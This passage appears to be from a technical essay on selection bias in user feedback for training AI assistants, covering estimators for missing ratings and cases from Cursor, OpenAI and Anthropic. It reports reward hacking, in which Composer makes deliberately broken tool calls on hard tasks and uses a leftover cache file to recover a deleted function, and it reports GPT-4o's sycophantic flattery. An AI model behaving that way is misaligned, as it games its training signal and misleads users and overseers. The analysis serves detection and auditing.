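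The retention result is better evidence than a correlation between predicted and actual hearts, since users can leave without clicking anything. But it compares different people, and those who give hearts may already be friendlier towards the product. The 28% rise in the heart rate was also only 0.028 percentage points, from 0.1% to 0.128% of messages. If a rise of that size had the same effect on retention as an equal difference between users, the odds of staying would rise by about 0.02%. The result supports hearts as a signal of something good, but it gives almost no reason to think that the rise made more users stay.

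Han and colleagues recommend judging releases with the heart model alongside checks on helpfulness, factual accuracy, instruction following and safety, because the heart model alone would overweight positive tone. They also suggest rewarding hearts only when the helpfulness score is high. This would address farewells in response to gibberish, but it would help with valid refusals only if the helpfulness model scored them well.

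### Broken tool calls at Cursor

Composer calls tools to read files and run terminal commands while it works on a user's code. Cursor, which became Grok Build in November 2026 (Bonifacic, 2026, *Cursor has been officially Grok-ified*), originally discarded examples with invalid tool calls before training. Jackson and colleagues report that Composer learned to make invalid calls on tasks where it was likely to fail, because it never received a negative reward for them.

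Suppose success gets a reward of +1, failure gets −1, and the model has a 20% chance of success on some task. Trying gives an average reward of 0.2 × 1 + 0.8 × (−1) = −0.6. A discarded record counts as 0, so a broken call gives a higher reward than trying, even though the user loses a 20% chance of working code. With these rewards, a broken call beats trying on any task where the chance of success is below 50%.

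Training can make broken calls more likely even when they are left out of the training data. It lowers the probability of actions that score badly, and the probabilities of all actions must add up to one. When attempts at a hard task lose probability, broken calls gain some of it.

The strength of this effect depends on what the training method compares each reward with. Many methods subtract an average reward, called a baseline, and reinforce only outputs that score above it. The table continues the example of a task with a 20% chance of success.

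| Baseline | Average score for trying | Effect on broken calls |
|---|---|---|
| Zero | −0.6 | More common |
| Average over all tasks, if 70% succeed (+0.4) | −1.0 | More common, and on more tasks |
| Average of the surviving attempts at this task (−0.6) | 0 | No overall push |
| Average of all attempts at this task, if half are broken and count as −1 (−0.8) | +0.2 | Less common |

In the second row, the method in effect treats a discarded record as an average result, so breaking the call scores better than trying on every task with less than a 70% chance of success. The method in the third row looks safe, but it needs several attempts at the same task, and live traffic usually provides only one per request. A method that learns from live traffic therefore needs a broader average. *SynPlanResearch-R1* (2026), a paper on training research agents, does something similar to the last row, keeping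 incomplete attempts in the average but not training on them directly. The value assigned to those attempts matters, because if they counted as 0 instead of −1, the average would be −0.3, trying would score −0.3, and the incentive to break calls would return.

Cursor solved this by including broken calls as negative examples. If a broken call scores as low as a failed attempt, trying is better whenever there is any chance of success. With a smaller penalty, such as −0.8, breaking the call would still score better on average on tasks with less than a 10% chance of success.

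### Clarifying questions and intended zeros

Composer's second trick, asking clarifying questions instead of making risky edits, worked for the same reason, because a question earned 0, which is higher than −0.6. The first solution wouldn't work here, because asking is sometimes the right response. Jackson and colleagues wanted Composer to ask when a request was ambiguous, but the incentive to ask never reversed.

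A small penalty for asking questions would create such a reversal. If the penalty were 0.2, asking would be worthwhile only when the chance of success was below 40%. The right penalty depends on how much a question bothers users and how often their answers help, neither of which can be inferred from the edits.

Another Cursor product shows that a reward of zero for doing nothing can be sensible. In *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*, Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain describe training a model that suggests code as people type. In their simplified version, an accepted suggestion earns 0.75, a rejected one earns −0.25, and showing nothing earns 0. The expected reward for showing a suggestion is therefore positive only if the chance of acceptance is above 25%, which is the threshold the team wanted. The new model made 21% fewer suggestions, and its acceptance rate was 28% higher. Together, these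 figures imply about as many accepted suggestions as before, with fewer interruptions. Someone typing loses little when no suggestion appears, whereas a broken call wastes the time of someone who asked for an edit.

### Whether real users expose the tricks

Jackson and colleagues argue that learning from real users increases a model's incentive to cheat but also makes cheating harder to get away with. In a simulation, a model that cheats just gets a higher score, but real users are trying to get something done and won't tolerate cheating. If the reward captures what users want, raising it must improve the model, and each attempt to cheat reveals a flaw to fix.

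The argument is somewhat persuasive for the second incident, because the team could see that edits were falling. In the first incident, users who received broken calls may well have been annoyed, but the training step discarded the examples that would have shown their annoyance. Users can expose a trick only through data that the operator keeps. Tricks can also be found in simulations if they are monitored. Cursor says that agentic monitoring tools found later workarounds on artificial training tasks, including one in which Composer 2.5 recovered a deleted function's signature from a leftover cache file.

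The company's success measures need the same scrutiny. In a live test of Composer 1.5, edits persisted in users' code 2.28% more often, and dissatisfied follow-up messages fell by 3.13%. These are good signs if the measures include every request. If a measure includes only requests that led to an edit, the model can improve it by avoiding hard edits. Suppose 50 requests are easy and 90% of their edits persist, while another 50 are hard and 30% of their edits persist. If the model makes an edit for every request, 60 edits persist, a rate of 60%. If it instead asks questions on 20 of the hard requests and those questions lead to no edits, only 54 edits persist, but the rate rises to 67.5% because the measure includes only 80 requests.

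Cursor's *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026) describes a more active approach, in which training penalizes poor tool use, such as writing a to-do list and leaving items unfinished. The team also watches for new habits and adds rewards to correct them. In one case the model began putting long passages of reasoning into code comments, and in another it started using only the terminal.

### Why developers discard failed attempts

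Discarding failures can be a reasonable engineering choice. *SimpleTIR* (2025) trains models to solve problems over several turns with a code tool. It drops any attempt containing a turn with neither a complete block of code nor a final answer, because such turns are rare in successful attempts and tend to precede a collapse in training. *Training Multi-Image Vision Agents via End2End Reinforcement Learning* (2025) excludes attempts that run too long or never reach an answer, partly so that penalties don't discourage the model from exploring over many steps.

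The evidence is mixed on whether to discard attempts that hit the length limit. A model may have been close to a correct answer when the limit cut it off, so counting the attempt as wrong adds noise. *AceReason-Nemotron 1.1* (2025) gives that reason for discarding such attempts, but found that the model did better when they counted against it in the last stage of training, which had the longest limit. In small trials, Cursor saw no benefit from discarding them and kept them.

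Discarding overlong attempts also increases their number. *Breaking Training Bottlenecks* (2026), a study of coding models, found that replies grew towards the length limit faster when more of these attempts were discarded. Discarding 30% had almost the same effect as discarding all of them. This resembles the broken tool calls, although the model hasn't necessarily learned to avoid failure. Once long replies carry no penalty, training no longer discourages them. The best final results came from discarding an overlong attempt only if its answer wasn't wrong and it hadn't become repetitive.

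Missing records can be hard to detect from the usual training charts. *What Broke & Why* (2026) describes a run in which many good attempts hit the limit, so a setting that discards such attempts removed most of each batch. Learning stalled, and nothing in the loss, the main number that engineers watch, showed why. Raising the limit solved the problem by letting good attempts finish.

Filtering can also remove useful lessons. *Terminal Agents* (2026), a survey of AI agents that work through a command line, notes that failed installations and abandoned repairs show more directly than the final successful commands how to recover from a mistake. If developers keep only successful attempts, the training data may not include those recoveries. *ClawGym II* (2026) discards the branches left behind when its software regenerates a reply after a malformed tool call. This avoids training on duplicates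 but leaves malformed calls unpenalized, so developers using the method should at least count them.

### Auditing the exclusions

An operator can check for these problems without any ratings, because they concern what the assistant did and what happened to the record. The audit has four steps:

1. Count every reply served, using the servers' own records instead of the training file. Include refusals, replies that a safety filter stopped, broken calls and replies cut off at the limit.
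2. Trace each missing record to the rule that removed it. The replies served, minus the exclusions for each reason, should equal the rows in the training file.
3. Compare the exclusion rates before and after training, separately for each reason and kind of task.
4. Take the refusals and judge separately whether refusing was right.

The example below shows what the first three steps can reveal. An assistant that uses tools initially satisfies 60% of users. Training then adds 50,000 broken calls per million replies, all on tasks where an attempt would have succeeded 20% of the time. Users who opt out are as satisfied as the rest, and everyone whose reply was stopped, broken or cut off is dissatisfied.

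| | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Replies served | 1,000,000 | 1,000,000 |
| Removed: user opted out | 100,000 | 100,000 |
| Removed: safety filter stopped the reply | 2,000 | 2,000 |
| Removed: broken tool call | 10,000 | 60,000 |
| Removed: cut off at the length limit | 5,000 | 5,000 |
| Rows kept | 883,000 | 833,000 |
| Satisfied users among rows kept | 540,000 | 530,000 |
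| Satisfied rate, rows kept | 61.2% | 63.6% |
| Satisfied rate, all but opt-outs | 60.0% | 58.9% |

Even if every user gave an honest rating, an analyst with only the kept rows would report that satisfaction rose by more than two points, when it actually fell by about one. The sixfold increase in broken calls is the warning sign, but much smaller increases would also be detectable. With a million replies in each period, a rise from 1.0% to 1.1% is about seven standard errors.

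Training can raise the exclusion rate, but the rate can also rise because users bring harder tasks or a software update breaks a tool. The operator can separate these explanations by running the old and new versions of the assistant on the same stored requests with the same tools. If only the new version makes broken tool calls, and mainly on hard tasks, training is the likely cause.

The reason for an exclusion also determines what to do with the record. A broken call should count as a failure. Replies lost to a server outage can stay out if the outage hit at random and affected every version equally. Records from users who opted out or deleted their chats must stay out, so the operator can report how many there were but not how satisfied those users were.

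Published work offers examples of how to disclose refusals. *AI-Mediated Communication Can Steer Collective Opinion* (2026), a study of how language models edit people's writing, excludes refusals from its analysis but reports each model's refusal rate. Cursor's report on Composer 2 notes that safety filters refused five of GPT-5.4's tasks on one benchmark, and that those tasks scored 0. Excluding refused tasks instead of scoring them 0 can change the result. For example, on a benchmark of 100 tasks, excluding five refused ones would raise a score from 66.5% to 70%.

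Ratings alone are not enough to judge refusals. *Longitudinal Monitoring of LLM Content Moderation of Social Issues* (2025) cites user studies in which people generally preferred refusals that included an explanation and offered alternatives. A rating may therefore reflect how politely the assistant declined, even when it should have helped. Reviewers should instead apply a written policy to a random sample of requests. The sample must include requests that the assistant answered, or reviewers will miss harmful ones that the assistant should have refused.

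A single refusal rate can hide a serious decline. In this invented sample of 10,000 requests, 500 are harmful:

| | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful requests refused | 400 of 500 (80%) | 305 of 500 (61%) |
| Harmless requests refused | 190 of 9,500 (2%) | 285 of 9,500 (3%) |
| All refusals | 590 (5.9%) | 590 (5.9%) |

The overall refusal rate hasn't changed, but the assistant now agrees to almost twice as many harmful requests and wrongly turns away 50% more people.

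## Telling missing ratings apart from ratings that mislead

Collecting more ratings wouldn't make them a good way to judge refusals, because some users dislike a refusal even when it was right. Ordinary replies can have the opposite problem, when users like an answer that is wrong or bad for them.

A worse answer can get better ratings for two reasons. The users who rate it may not be typical, or typical users may sincerely approve of it. Only the first is a missing-data problem, so a complete set of ratings would fix it but not the second.

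### A third answer style

A satisfied user may be mistaken. We call a reply sound if it would still seem good to someone who knew the facts and how things turned out. Suppose the operator of styles A and B adds style C, which tells users they are right. Style C satisfies 80% of its users, and satisfied and dissatisfied users are equally likely to rate it, but only half of its replies are sound.

| | Style A | Style B | Style C |
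|---|---|---|---|
| Thumbs-up share of volunteered ratings | 48% | 75% | 80% |
| Satisfied rate, q | 70% | 60% | 80% |
| Sound replies | 65% | 60% | 50% |
| Error from who rates, in points | −22 | +15 | 0 |
| Error from what users approve of, in points | +5 | 0 | +30 |

The two errors add up to the gap between the thumbs-up share and the share of sound replies. If every user rated, the first error would disappear and A would overtake B. C would still rank first, even though it has the fewest sound replies.

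A bandit with complete ratings would settle on C and have low regret measured in satisfied users. Its regret measured in sound replies would be 0.15 per reply relative to A, or 150,000 per million, and would keep growing with traffic. A shadow variable wouldn't help, because it recovers the satisfied rate, and C has the highest satisfied rate.

The log doesn't record soundness in any row. A statistician could call soundness a missing value too, but there are no observed cases to generalise from, and a higher rating rate doesn't add any.

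### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

In April 2025, OpenAI released a version of GPT-4o, then a widely used ChatGPT model, that flattered users, validated their doubts, fueled their anger and urged impulsive actions. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the rollout began on April 24 and finished the next day. By April 27, OpenAI had concluded that the model was misbehaving, and late that night it changed the model's standing instructions. On April 28, it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

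The update combined several changes involving user feedback, memory and fresher data, including a new reward based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down from ChatGPT users. OpenAI believes that together these changes weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. It also says that user feedback sometimes favors agreeable replies and probably amplified the shift toward sycophancy.

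Each change had looked beneficial by itself. As an invented example, suppose the primary reward scores a balanced reply 0.10 above a flattering one, and each of three changes adds 0.04 in favor of flattery. The balanced reply still scores higher with any one or two of the changes, but with all three the flattering reply leads by 0.02, and training pushes the model towards it.

Before launch, OpenAI gave the new version to a small number of users in an A/B test. Such tests measure thumbs ratings, choices between two replies shown side by side, and usage. The results were favorable, and the company's offline evaluations generally looked good too. Some expert testers said that the model's behavior "felt" slightly off, but their concerns were more about tone and style. OpenAI had no pre-launch evaluation that tracked sycophancy. It launched the version based on the users' favorable response,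 and later called that the wrong decision.

Neither this account nor OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, an earlier statement, reports the share of replies that users rated, how much weight thumbs had in training, or how the reward treated replies without a thumb. Informative silence could have contributed. Suppose 65% of users were satisfied with the old version and 60% with the new one. By the odds rule, the new version would get the higher thumbs-up share if κ were more than 1.24 times as high for the old version. That could happen if people who disliked the flattery moved on without clicking, but neither statement gives evidence that they did.

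There is better evidence that many people really like this kind of reply. In *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025) asked participants in experiments to judge replies, instead of relying on users to volunteer ratings. Participants clearly preferred AI that validates the user unconditionally, and the effects held across scenarios and participant traits. Differences in who chooses to rate can't explain that result, though people who join experiments may not be typical of ChatGPT's users.

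Usage figures, which include silent users, point the same way. Schechner, Jin and Hagey (2025), in *Sam Altman's sprint to correct OpenAI's direction and fend off Google*, report that relying on user feedback significantly increased the number of people using ChatGPT each day. If large numbers of silent users had disliked the result, daily use should have suffered. The article covers GPT-4o more broadly, not just the April update, so it doesn't establish what happened that week. Still, it suggests that return visits, which can help detect unhappy silent users, are a poor check on flattery, because flattered users may come back more often.

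ziyunli, in a blog post of the same title, quotes a further passage from the article. ChatGPT showed users pairs of replies millions of times a day, and OpenAI trained GPT-4o on which ones they preferred, despite warnings from some staff that overusing such signals could make the model unsafe. Pairs remove one source of bias, since the same user sees both replies. But users can still skip the question. If 60% prefer the balanced reply, the flattering one gets more votes once its supporters answer more than 1.5 times as often.

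OpenAI was also monitoring user feedback when it decided to withdraw the update. The company doesn't say what kind of feedback this was or why it differed from the A/B test. The full rollout reached people who hadn't been in the test, so the test's raters may have been unrepresentative. It also gave people more time with the model, so a first impression may have worn off. OpenAI's earlier statement favors the second explanation, since the company said it had focused too much on short-term feedback and had not fully accounted for how people's interactions with ChatGPT change over time.

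### How OpenAI has used feedback since

Most of the remedies OpenAI announced concern the behavior that ratings reward. It promised to weigh long-term satisfaction heavily, to add sycophancy to its pre-launch evaluations, and to block a launch over testers' concerns even when A/B tests look good. It also planned an opt-in test phase for users who want to give direct feedback. Those users may give explanations that a thumbs-up or thumbs-down can't convey, but because they volunteer, they are probably less typical of all users than the people who already rate responses.

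In August 2025, OpenAI wrote that it had "changed how we use feedback" and was working on measuring long-term usefulness, not just whether users liked an answer in the moment. Its *GPT‑5 system card* reports significant advances in minimizing sycophancy. But in December 2025, its chief executive, Sam Altman, told staff to improve ChatGPT through "better use of user signals". Schechner and colleagues report that these signals include one-click feedback, and that Altman thinks OpenAI has mitigated the worst effects of that feedback.

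A later example shows a safer use of volunteered feedback. When OpenAI released GPT-5.5 Instant in May 2026, it reported 37.3% fewer inaccurate claims on difficult conversations that users had flagged for factual errors, according to Axios' *OpenAI makes default ChatGPT more personal* (2026). The users' flags select the test cases, but the score depends on accuracy, so a model can't raise it by being agreeable. The test cases still leave out errors that users believed and so didn't flag.

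The same feedback can have both faults. When OpenAI announced that it would retire GPT-4o on February 13, 2026, some users protested, partly because they found the newer model cold. Fortune (2026) reports that 0.1% of ChatGPT users still used GPT-4o every day, perhaps 100,000 people. Even if their attachment was sincere, it doesn't show what the other 99.9% wanted or that the model was good for the people who loved it.

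### Highly rated conversations on Claude

In a study of Claude published in January 2026, Sharma and colleagues examined more directly what users approve of. They looked for conversations with "disempowerment potential", meaning those that could lead users to form false beliefs, make value judgements that weren't really their own, or act against their values. Claude Opus 4.5 graded each conversation from none to severe. Severe cases are rare in ordinary traffic. The most common kind, involving false beliefs, appears in about one in 1,300 conversations.

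Among the more than 500,000 rated conversations, those with moderate or severe potential to distort users' beliefs, value judgements or actions had a higher thumbs-up share than the baseline, for all three kinds of harm. When the transcript showed signs that the harm had actually occurred, the thumbs-up share was well below the baseline for value judgements and actions, where users often expressed regret. It stayed above the baseline for users who had adopted false beliefs.

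Users can discover that some advice was bad. In one group of cases, people sent partners or relatives messages that Claude had drafted, then wrote that they immediately regretted it. But if Claude confirms a user's false theory that they are under surveillance, the user may never find out that it was wrong. Asking users for a second rating later could therefore correct the ratings of advice they acted on, but correcting the ratings of responses that confirmed false beliefs requires someone who knows the facts.

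The low ratings after regret are partly a result of how regret was measured, though. Sharma and colleagues could detect regret only when a user returned to the same conversation and expressed it, and a user who has just complained is unlikely to click thumbs-up. They acknowledge that other users may have regretted an action without telling Claude.

Missing data could also explain the high ratings. Suppose 85% of ratings were positive in conversations with disempowerment potential and 80% were positive elsewhere. Users could be equally satisfied in both groups if κ were about 30% lower in the first, perhaps because people who confide in an assistant are reluctant to rate it negatively. The study can't rule this out because it has no ratings from silent users. The experiments by Cheng and colleagues make honest approval the more likely explanation, at least for flattery.

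The grading adds some uncertainty. More than 95% of Claude's grades were within one level of a human's, but this is a lenient test because there are only four levels. A grader that always answered "mild" would be within one level of every human grade except "severe".

People may also disagree about which replies are harmful. In one of the study's synthetic examples, an overwhelmed user who hasn't eaten asks the assistant to "just decide for me". One reply tells the user to stop work and eat. The other gives the same advice but leaves the decision to the user. Sharma and colleagues class the first as disempowering, but a preference model, which predicts which reply people would prefer, scored it higher. Many people would also prefer the first reply. An operator has to say what a good reply would have been before calling a rating misleading.

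A bias in raw ratings need not carry over into training. Sharma and colleagues generated 32 replies to each of 360 prompts designed to invite disempowering answers, then chose among them with the same preference model, which was trained to favor helpful, honest and harmless replies. This did not change the share of disempowering replies much. The model's other training may have offset users' preference for such replies, but it didn't reliably steer Claude away from them.

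### Why the trend is ambiguous

The thumbs-up share in the Claude data was 75.7% in October 2024, fell to 72.8% in December, and reached 83.7% by October 2025. With about 43,000 ratings a month, the sampling error is around 0.2 percentage points, which is too small to explain the rise. Disempowerment potential also became more common among rated conversations, increasing sharply around June 2025.

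Anthropic and the researchers warn that the mix of people who rate, and of what they rate, may have changed. That could make it look as if Claude was winning approval by becoming more disempowering, even if it was not. As models improve, users have fewer basic failures to complain about, so other kinds of conversations make up a larger share of the ratings even if they are no more common than before.

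Suppose there were 100,000 ratings, split as they were in October 2024, with 75,700 thumbs-up and 24,300 thumbs-down. Removing 9,600 of the thumbs-down would raise the positive share to 83.7%. If 3,000 of the original ratings came from conversations with disempowerment potential, and none of those were removed, their share would rise from 3.0% to 3.3% even though their number stayed the same.

Those 9,600 thumbs-down could have disappeared because Claude wrote broken code less often. Or dissatisfied users could have become about 40% less likely to rate, with satisfaction unchanged. Either change would lower the number of thumbs-down per million replies, so an operator with the full log couldn't use that rate to tell them apart.

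A change in topics explains only some of the trend. Software development made up a shrinking share of the ratings while personal topics grew, but disempowerment potential also became more common within the high-risk topics. That doesn't prove that Claude's behavior changed, because different people may have been rating within each topic, or the same people may have become more willing to discuss vulnerable subjects.

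Sharma and colleagues also checked whether topics became more popular in months when they had more disempowerment potential. The correlation was 0.92 for mental health and −0.92 for software development. These figures are weaker evidence than they look, since any two quantities that drift steadily over 14 months will be strongly correlated. They add that mental health could gain share even if users disliked disempowering replies, as long as users disliked them less in that topic than in others.

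### Judging the same replies a second time

An operator can separate the problem of missing ratings from that of misleading ratings by taking two samples of replies from each style, one of replies that users rated without being asked and one from a randomised request for ratings. Judges who can't see the ratings then decide whether each reply was sound.

The table shows the results for the three styles if every user who is asked answers. Among satisfied users, 80% received a sound reply in styles A and B, and 55% did in style C. Among dissatisfied users, 30% did in every style. Among users who are equally satisfied, soundness does not affect who volunteers a rating.

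| | Style A | Style B | Style C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Volunteered ratings: thumbs-up | 48% | 75% | 80% |
| The same replies: judged sound | 54% | 68% | 50% |
| Ratings from randomly asked users: thumbs-up | 70% | 60% | 80% |
| The same replies: judged sound | 65% | 60% | 50% |

For A and B, the thumbs-up share changes when the operator asks a random sample of users for ratings, so the users who volunteer ratings aren't typical. For C, the share stays the same, but the judges approve of far fewer replies than the users do. More ratings from randomly sampled users would correct the comparison between A and B but wouldn't help with C, where the operator would need to give ratings less weight or ask users a different question.

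Judging only the replies that users chose to rate would be a mistake. It would expose C, but B would still score 68% to A's 54%, because those replies are unrepresentative. A company that keeps rated conversations for years and deletes the rest after a month could easily make this mistake, however good its judges were.

The operator should also compare users and judges reply by reply. In the random sample for style B, both approve of 60% of replies, but they disagree on 24%. Half of these satisfied the user without being sound, and the other half were sound but left the user dissatisfied. Training on individual ratings would reward the first group and penalise the second.

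About 200 judged replies would be plenty to show the 30-point gap for style C. Distinguishing A's 65% from B's 60% would take around 1,500 per style, which is expensive if an expert has to judge each one.

Who should judge a reply depends on what it is about. An expert can check factual claims, but should check them individually rather than give an overall impression, since experts may like agreeable answers too. For advice about a relationship or a job, the user is often a better judge after a few weeks, because an expert could say whether the advice was careful but not whether it fitted the user's values.

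Later judgements can bring back the original problem, because users who regret taking the advice may be less likely to answer.

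## Estimating satisfaction from incomplete ratings

In the comparison of users and judges, the operator could see that style A satisfies 70% of its users because everyone who was asked for a rating gave one. Most operators have only the ratings that users volunteer. They can still estimate the satisfied rate, but each method relies on a different assumption about silent users.

| Method | What has to be true | What the operator needs besides ratings |
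|---|---|---|
| Outcome model, inverse weighting or both combined | Ratings are missing at random (MAR) | Recorded facts that explain who rates |
| Shadow variable | The extra column affects rating only through satisfaction | That column for every reply, rated or not |
| Priors on rating habits | Users' habits fall in the range the operator expects | Knowledge from outside the log |
| Model judge | The judge's mistakes are small, or the same for each style | The text of every conversation |

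### Predicting the missing answers

An outcome model predicts satisfaction from the recorded facts, X. Write m(X) for the predicted satisfied rate among replies that share those facts, and n for the number of replies. Then

estimate = (1/n) × the sum of m(X) over all n replies.

The operator fits the model to the rated replies, uses it to predict satisfaction for every reply, and averages the predictions. When topic is the only recorded fact, this method is the same as the weighting by topic that earlier gave the correct 70% for style A.

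The model's predictions can be unreliable when users never rate some kinds of reply. Suppose a tenth of style A's replies went to people using a developer interface that has no thumbs. The model would still make predictions for them by extrapolating from users who had the buttons, but the log would contain no ratings to check those predictions against. Mahrooghi and colleagues rule this out by assuming that every group has some chance of leaving a rating. Inverse weighting requires the same assumption.

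### Weighting the answers that arrived

Inverse weighting uses a model of who rates. If g(X) is the chance that a user with recorded facts X leaves a rating, then

estimate = (1/n) × the sum of Y/g(X) over the rated replies.

Each rating also counts for similar users who didn't rate. Style A's coders rate 0.8% of replies, or one in 125, so their 4,320 thumbs-up count 125 times each and represent 540,000 satisfied coders. The other users rate 6.05% of replies, so their 9,680 thumbs-up count about 16.5 times each and represent 160,000 satisfied users. The total is 700,000 satisfied users out of a million. The method comes from survey sampling, and Mahrooghi and colleagues credit it to Horvitz and Thompson (1952).

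The method is sensitive to errors in small probabilities. An operator with two topics can count how often each group rates, but one with thousands of combinations of topic, language and reply length has to estimate those rates with a model, which will sometimes be wrong. If the model estimated the coders' rate at 0.6% instead of 0.8%, their thumbs-up would count as 720,000 satisfied coders, although there are only 600,000. The estimate for style A would rise to 88%.

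Dividing by the sum of the weights instead of by n reduces the error. This "self-normalised" estimate is 73% with the same mistake. It also varies less when the log is small. With 10,000 replies, one extra thumbs-up from a coder raises the plain estimate by 1.25 percentage points and the self-normalised one by about 0.4.

Another common fix is to set a floor for the estimated probabilities so that no rating gets an enormous weight. Palomba cites research that warns against choosing such cut-offs ad hoc. For the two styles, for example, a floor of 1% lowers the plain estimate to 59% for A and 58% for B, so most of the ten-point gap disappears.

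### Combining the two

The doubly robust estimator starts from the outcome model's predictions and uses the ratings to correct them:

estimate = (1/n) × the sum over all replies of [ m(X) + R × (Y − m(X)) / g(X) ].

R is 1 for a rated reply and 0 for an unrated one, so an unrated reply contributes only its prediction. A rated reply also contributes the prediction's error, weighted up to represent similar users who stayed silent. The table shows the estimate for style A when one or both models leave out the topic.

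| | Rating probabilities by topic | One rating probability for everyone, 2.9% |
|---|---|---|
| Predictions by topic, 90% and 40% | 70% | 70% |
| One prediction for everyone, 48% | 70% | 48% |

In practice, both models are usually a little wrong. Within a group of similar users, the error in the estimate is then

(error in the prediction) × (1 − true rating probability / estimated rating probability).

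If the prediction is 5 points too high and the estimated rating probability is 25% too high, the estimate is off by only 1 point, because the two errors are multiplied. Palomba's guarantee requires the product of the two models' errors to shrink faster than one over the square root of the number of replies, which can happen even if neither error shrinks that fast alone. Survey statisticians use the estimator for the same reason when they combine a sample of volunteers with a random sample. According to *Debiased machine learning for combining probability and non-probability survey data* (2025), the estimator doesn't converge as slowly as the flexible machine-learning models it uses.

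Multiplication can also increase the error. If the estimated rating probability is a third of the true one, the outcome model's 5-point error becomes a 10-point error in the other direction, and the operator would have done better using the outcome model alone. Mistakes of that size are easy to make when rating rates are very low.

Mahrooghi and colleagues note that with a few topics and simple counts, all three estimators give the same number. That agreement isn't evidence that ratings are MAR. If dissatisfied users of style A were 2.5 times as likely to rate as satisfied ones within each topic, all three estimators would give 55%, and collecting more ratings would only narrow the interval around it.

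### Propensity weighting in recommender systems

In *Recommendations as Treatments*, Schnabel, Swaminathan and colleagues (2016) brought inverse weighting to recommender ratings. They call the chance of seeing a rating its "propensity", a term from medical statistics for a patient's chance of getting a treatment.

One of their simulations shows how an incomplete log can mislead someone testing a model. They filled in a full table of film ratings and then revealed 5% of it, with high ratings more likely to appear. They compared two sets of predictions that wrongly gave five stars to the same number of films. Users would give those films one star in the first set and four stars in the second, so the second set was clearly better.

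| Average error, in stars | True | Visible ratings only | Inverse weighting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Predicts five stars for some one-star films | 0.102 | 0.011 | 0.102 |
| Predicts five stars for some four-star films | 0.026 | 0.173 | 0.026 |

The visible ratings put the two models in the wrong order because users seldom rate films they would give one star, which hides the first model's mistakes. Inverse propensity weighting recovers the true errors, but here the researchers knew the propensities exactly because they had set them.

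Propensities for real data must be estimated, and Schnabel and colleagues tried two ways of doing this. For coat ratings they collected from 290 paid workers, they predicted who would rate which coat from recorded facts such as age, location and coat type. This assumes MAR. Weighting reduced the squared error of the predicted ratings on randomly chosen coats by 9%. For the Yahoo music ratings that Marlin and colleagues collected, they let the propensity depend on the rating itself. They estimated it by comparing the volunteered ratings with 5% of the ratings for randomly chosen songs, about 2,700 ratings. Weighting then reduced the squared error by 48%. The two datasets differ in many ways, so the random sample may not fully explain why the reduction was larger for the music ratings.

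The second source doesn't require MAR, because it gives satisfied and dissatisfied users separate weights. In style A, a thumbs-up would count 50 times and a thumbs-down 20 times. These weights add nothing when estimating a single average, because the operator needs the satisfied rate from the random sample to calculate them, and applying them gives the same rate. They are useful for training, where a few thousand random ratings can correct hundreds of thousands of volunteered ones.

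Schnabel and colleagues also used the same weights for every song. An operator who used the same weights for both styles would repeat the original mistake. Pooling A and B gives rating probabilities of 2.9% for satisfied users and 3.3% for dissatisfied ones. Weights based on these probabilities give self-normalised estimates of 51% for A and 77% for B.

Later research on recommenders has added doubly robust versions, which *Addressing Correlated Latent Exogenous Variables in Debiased Recommender Systems* (2025) describes as more effective at removing bias. That paper uses "missing at random" for the case where a plain average is already unbiased, which is closer to MCAR. Researchers have also studied cases where something unrecorded affects both satisfaction and whether the user rates. For example, a user in a hurry may be harder to please and less likely to click. *PUID* (2026) explains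 that propensities estimated from recorded facts are wrong in such cases. One group of methods assumes that the true propensity lies within some distance of the estimate, chosen by the researcher, and trains the model for the worst case in that range. The ratings can't show whether the chosen distance is large enough.

### Solving for silence with a shadow variable

If satisfaction itself affects who rates, the operator needs another kind of information, such as a shadow variable. Suppose the log records whether the user copied the reply. In style A, half of satisfied users and 10% of dissatisfied users do so, and copying has no effect of its own on rating. A million replies then look like this:

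| | Copied | Did not copy |
|---|---|---|
| Thumbs-up | 7,000 | 7,000 |
| Thumbs-down | 1,500 | 13,500 |
| Silent | 371,500 | 599,500 |

Let x be the odds of silence for satisfied users, meaning the number who stay silent for each one who rates, and let y be the same for dissatisfied users. Copying doesn't change these odds, so the same x and y apply to both columns:

- Copied: 7,000x + 1,500y = 371,500
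- Did not copy: 7,000x + 13,500y = 599,500

Subtracting the first equation from the second leaves 12,000y = 228,000, so y = 19. Substituting this into the first equation gives x = 49. Each thumbs-up therefore represents 50 satisfied users, the one who rated and 49 who didn't. Thumbs-up make up 1.4% of replies, so the satisfied rate is 1.4% × 50 = 70%.

A shortcut using copying rates gives the same answer. Users copy 38% of all replies, 50% of those with a thumbs-up and 10% of those with a thumbs-down. The overall rate is 28 points above the thumbs-down rate, and the thumbs-up rate is 40 points above it, so the estimated satisfaction rate is 28/40, or 70%. With a million replies, the standard error is about 0.8 percentage points.

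*Identification and Doubly Robust Estimation of Data Missing Not at Random* (Miao, Tchetgen Tchetgen and Geng, 2015) sets out the general theory. When satisfaction and the shadow variable are both binary, there are five equations in five unknowns, with a unique solution as long as the two variables are related. One of the paper's examples is a study of children's mental health in Connecticut. Some teachers didn't return their assessments, possibly because of what they would have reported, but the researchers had a parent's report for every child. A parent's opinion probably matches the teacher's to some extent, but it is unlikely to affect whether the teacher returns the form, given what the teacher thinks.

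Copying is a less convincing shadow variable than the parent's report, because someone who copies a reply often leaves the window to paste it elsewhere and may never return to rate it. The next table shows what the method would estimate if copiers were less likely to rate than equally satisfied users who didn't copy. Users of styles A and B have the same copying habits.

| How much less likely copiers are to rate | Estimate for A (true rate 70%) | Estimate for B (true rate 60%) |
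|---|---|---|
| No difference | 70% | 60% |
| 10% | 76% | 65% |
| 20% | 82% | 71% |
| 30% | 91% | 79% |
| 40% | No possible answer | 89% |

The estimates are too high because most copiers are satisfied, so the method attributes their extra silence to satisfied users in general. At 40%, the equations for A give negative odds of silence, which would alert the operator to the problem. Smaller violations give believable but wrong estimates. If copying reduced rating equally in both styles, A would still have the higher estimate. If it reduced rating by 20% in B and not at all in A, B would appear better, at 71% to A's 70%.

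Wang and colleagues instead model a copy as the feedback itself, which appears only when a user both likes the reply and acts on it. An operator should choose one of these roles for a signal, since each depends on a different assumption about why people copy.

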